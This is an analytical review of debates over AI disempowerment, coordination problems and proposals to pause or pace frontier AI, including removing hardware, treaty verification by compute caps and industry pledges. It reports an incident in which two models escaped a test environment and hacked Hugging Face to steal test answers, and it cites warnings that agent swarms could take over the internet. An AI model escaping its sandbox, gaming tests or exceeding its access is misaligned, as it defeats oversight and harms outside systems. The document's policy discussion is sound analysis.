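Krueger argued that even if alignment were solved, checking whether a particular system is aligned would still take substantial time and resources. A team that decides its AI seems fine and releases it will beat a team that takes the time to check. An aligned AI might also tell its user that it can build a successor that will win the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the user might accept. If every generation of AI brought the same choice, the chance of ten aligned successors in a row would be about 35%. This is a good argument against relying on aligned assistants, although the disaster it describes still comes from a misaligned system, built or released under competitive pressure.

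*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose their wages and political influence, but argues that a small group would keep theirs. People would still own the companies and collect the income from AI labour. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. The few dozen people who run the leading companies and countries could ask a truthful AI where events were heading, and would be few enough to reach a deal. The essay's guess is that with alignment solved, the disempowerment of all humans is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It adds that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

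If extreme concentration of power counts as a catastrophe, several of Krueger's critics already accept much of premise 3. If only extinction or the disempowerment of everyone counts, defending the premise requires explaining how the last powerful people lose control despite good advice.

### Whether good advice would be enough

One reason aligned AI might not prevent a catastrophe is that people may not want its advice. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, pointed out that an AI which follows its users' preferences doesn't make them any wiser. Some people would rather keep a cherished belief than hear that it is dangerous, and an aligned AI might respect that, so a person's death wouldn't prove that their AI was misaligned. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes people choosing AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and adopting ideologies that justify the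 choice. Its author found this scenario more convincing than expected.

Good advice doesn't remove a collective-action problem, in which each person does better by carrying on even though everyone would be better off if they all stopped. In Byrnes's example, half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty to end a race, but the other half think the idea is stupid, so the race continues. A company that knows it is in such a race still loses business if it slows down alone.

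Kulveit doubted that the assistants would really belong to individuals. Companies and governments develop and deploy most AI, and they may align it with their own rules and interests. In his example, somebody asks an AI how to avoid disempowerment and learns that the government needs massive reform. The AI then refuses to help further, because other systems loyal to the government supervise it.

Help from AI could also come too late. An AI that can guide an ordinary person through a political struggle can probably also do that person's job. If workers become unnecessary before they have good AI advisers, they will have little bargaining power left by the time they get the advice. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes the opposing view that a slow process, unlike a sudden takeover, gives people time to understand the problem and use AI to respond.

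People might also resist without any help from AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and his colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas societies also notice what is happening to them and organise against it. They can even react in advance, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Jedlička therefore expects major conflict over AI, possibly before AI has had its full effect. Such conflict would make a quiet loss of human power less likely, but a country in turmoil may find it harder to make agreements with its rivals.

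One of Krueger's co-authors was unsure whether collective-action problems get easier or harder to solve as everybody gets smarter together. Countries in an arms race might use AI diplomats to find a settlement they could not have found themselves. Or the diplomats might compete to make binding threats first, which would leave less room for compromise. The speed of the change matters too, so the disagreement is about whether aligned assistants would improve coordination faster than competition erodes human control.

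Most of the case on both sides is theoretical, because no society has ever been able to do without human labour. Historical comparisons support both sides. Oil states suggest that governments neglect people they do not need, although Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Nuclear weapons suggest that rivals can hold back when their own survival is at stake. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades and have still done too little.

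The evidence about delegation is more direct. Mattila, who was sceptical of Krueger's predictions, said that he and others already leave some personal choices to ChatGPT, which he would have doubted five years earlier. But people who ask a chatbot for advice can still ignore it. Greenblatt's side can point to ordinary shareholders, who often have little idea what their companies are doing and usually benefit from them anyway. Those companies still depend on human workers and managers, however, while Krueger's argument is about companies that no longer do.

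## Whether international coordination is possible and would be enough

Krueger asks for much more now than he did in 2023. In the Inside View interview he wanted people to be able to agree not to deploy certain kinds of system for now. By September 2026 he was calling for "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development", as Vennavally-Rao reported in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (2026). Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day. The earlier proposal would have let a developer build a dangerous system as long as it wasn't deployed, while a moratorium would also ban building it.

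Krueger's doubts about assurance give him a reason to ask for more than an agreement not to deploy dangerous systems. Such an agreement works only if somebody can tell which systems are dangerous, and a system can do harm before anyone deploys it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, to steal the answers to their test. A ban on deployment would not have covered one of the models, which Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes as an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

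### Removing the hardware

Krueger thinks the simplest way to enforce a moratorium is to get rid of giant AI data centres, recent chips and the advanced techniques used to make those chips. He told Mattila that all of this is so concentrated that governments could pause or eliminate it. People would keep their phones and ordinary computers.

He reaches this proposal by rejecting two alternatives. The first is to let people use AI as they like, and hope that it is aligned enough and that nobody feels forced to adopt systems they distrust. The second is for governments to allow the hardware but police its use, which he thinks would mean watching what everyone does on every computer. He considers that dangerous because of the power it would give the state, and likely to fail because past attempts at such control were imperfect. The remaining option is to remove the hardware and use the time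 this gains to work on the technical and social problems.

A government could take a middle course by licensing and inspecting large data centres without watching anybody's laptop. Removal also needs some surveillance, to check that nobody is building a data centre in secret, and it would not recall models that people have already downloaded. But Krueger's approach has an advantage, because factories and data centres are much easier to find than copies of a file.

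### What the industry has agreed to

Leading developers have moved towards Krueger's position, though none has accepted a moratorium. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause development if AI starts improving itself faster than society can manage, as The Irish Times reported in *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's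 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure keeps any laboratory from slowing down alone.

*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to slow down. Amodei wrote that AI was now speeding up its own development, and that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the entire internet.

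Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators, with the same access as employees, check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, but said that pacing progress did not mean halting model training.

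Altman backed the plan and promised to admit evaluators too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, replied "Dario is right", as Day reported in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (2026). Krueger welcomed the calls to slow down but told Vennavally-Rao that the plans were not "going far enough, fast enough".

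The agreements since then are weaker than Amodei's plan. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Axios' *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), the accord provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but the companies police themselves and President Trump called it only "morally binding". Amodei described the accord as "a start".

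A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange planned for November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on the dialogue and on a new channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These arrangements could help build trust, but neither country promised to hold back any AI system.

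In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed US legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Whether rivals would stop

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that a halt was infeasible. If every company in the democratic countries slowed down or stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries would keep going. He did not see how anyone could convince them to stop, because AI is so valuable to them and any agreement would be so hard to enforce. Dalrymple also said in 2026 that he no longer found global coordination plausible. But he puts the chance of doom at about 5%, so he has less need of an agreement than Krueger does.

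The objection is strongest against a unilateral halt, which is not what Krueger proposes. One reader of Amodei's essay replied that a worldwide slowdown would be unprecedented, but so would the technology, and that the difficulty of cooperating may be no easier to predict than the difficulty of aligning AI. Amodei's own plan now includes coordination with China, although he has doubts about how far it can go.

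Whether a government would keep such an agreement depends partly on how dangerous it thinks AI is. Suppose it values being the only country with superintelligence at 100 points, a world where nobody has it at 80, and extinction at 0. If building superintelligence has a probability *p* of killing everyone, then secretly breaking the agreement is worth 100 × (1 − *p*). This is more than 80 when *p* is below 20%, so the government gains by cheating unless inspectors are likely to catch it and the penalty is heavy. At a higher *p* it does better to comply, and mainly needs to know that its rivals are complying too. The numbers are invented, but a government with Dalrymple's view of the risk would be tempted to cheat and one with Krueger's would not. An agreement therefore becomes easier to keep as more governments come to see AI as dangerous.

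Governments may also overestimate what they would gain by winning the AI race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

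Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping the export controls that limit its supply of advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei argues the United States has ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. The controls slow China without its consent, and the United States could offer to relax them in negotiations. But China's leaders might refuse a deal that seemed designed to keep them in second place. Krueger's moratorium would stop both countries, which is fairer to China but would require the United States to give up its lead.

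### How inspectors could check compliance

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that shows what a halt would involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and each country would enforce the rules on its own companies and laboratories. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, and inspectors would monitor smaller runs down to 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would have to declare it and let inspectors in.

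A group that stayed below the limit on hardware could not quickly break the limit on training unless it linked many small clusters. An H100 running at about 40% of its top speed performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A run of 10^26 would take 100,000 of them about a month.

Inspectors would track chips from the factory onwards, but they would also need to know how the chips were being used, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. Inspectors might repeat a random sample of a data centre's declared work on chips they trusted and compare the results. They would have to do this without learning the company's secrets, and the treaty proposal acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. An agreement therefore needs technical research on verification, which "Pacing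 the Frontier" asked the government to support. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help inside companies, but a rival government would have to trust them too.

Limits on hardware may also become less effective. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that recent gains in model ability had come more from better algorithms than from extra computing power. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a cap at that level would have allowed them. The draft treaty's cap is a hundred times lower, but it would not stay low enough if better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability fivefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24, the treaty's cap, in just under three years.

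The draft treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Its drafters thought the scheme would work technically if governments adopted it straight away, but that new methods could undermine it and that the political will did not yet exist. Krueger's proposal is less exposed to this problem, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms as well as to train large models. Kaplan himself calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Removing most computing power would slow the search for better algorithms but not end it.

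### The power governments would gain

Mattila objects that this would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business. He argues that AI systems are code, so controlling them in the United States would go against the spirit, and perhaps the letter, of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He also expects the best-connected companies to gain from heavy regulation. He accepts strict controls on nuclear weapons but does not find the danger of more intelligent software self-evident. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it.

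Krueger shares some of this worry. A government can close a chip factory without reading anybody's messages, but to enforce a ban on research it has to find out what scientists are working on, and it might have to stop them from publishing. Kaplan's point therefore strengthens Mattila's objection, because the more progress depends on ideas, the more an agreement has to police them. The draft treaty proposal admits that its plan creates some risk of authoritarianism, but says the present course creates more.

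Without government controls, AI companies would decide how fast to develop AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that Amodei's company is winning that race, and he does not want the industry to regulate itself.

### What a halt would cost

A moratorium would also delay any benefits of more advanced AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and writes that his father died only a few years before a cure for his disease arrived. A halt would hurt investors too. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

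A rough calculation shows how much the length of the halt matters. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or nearly 0.4% of the 8 billion people alive. A one-year halt would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Eliminating a 5% risk would save 400 million lives on average, which would justify about 13 years of delay, and eliminating a 50% risk would justify more than a century. The calculation is optimistic about how many deaths AI could prevent, and it leaves out people not yet born, so counting them would justify a longer halt. But it suggests that people who accept a short pause can reasonably reject an indefinite one.

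A halt might also be hard to end. Chip factories take years to build, and the people who know how to run them would find other work. The draft treaty would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, but nobody yet knows how to show that such a system is safe, so a moratorium could outlast the danger. Krueger can answer that extinction would be permanent, while governments could rebuild the factories, even if slowly.

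### Using the time

In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a position between a moratorium and an unrestricted race, in which restraint and alignment research complement each other. He argues that restraint gives alignment researchers time they have to use, because a pause without progress on alignment would only postpone the danger.

Amodei makes a similar argument about timing. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could not have learned much about alignment from them. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

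Krueger wants to use the time for research too, but he thinks the technical problems could take decades. Removing the hardware, his preferred method, would deprive alignment researchers of the chips and capable models they need for their experiments, including the automated research that Chen and colleagues tested. A treaty that kept some data centres open under inspection would be harder to verify than a complete removal of AI chips, but it would make better use of the pause by letting this work continue.

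### National rules and careful developers

National rules are easier to adopt than a treaty. In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the United States regulate advanced AI much as it regulates aircraft. Independent testers would assess each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed.

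Such a law would make American companies more careful, but a power to block releases does not stop a company from training a dangerous model and running it internally, and it does not bind anyone abroad. If the United States went further and halted development at home, a rival six months behind and still working at the same pace would catch up in six months. Export controls could lengthen that delay, though probably not by decades. But national rules could achieve much of what a treaty would if the United States and China adopted similar ones and let each other's inspectors check compliance.

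A careful developer can sometimes hold back without any law. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. In his November essay, Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and rivals copy them to avoid losing recruits and customers. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks the practices at the "top" are still woefully inadequate. Even Amodei does not expect good examples to be enough, since two of the three steps in his September plan require companies or governments to coordinate.
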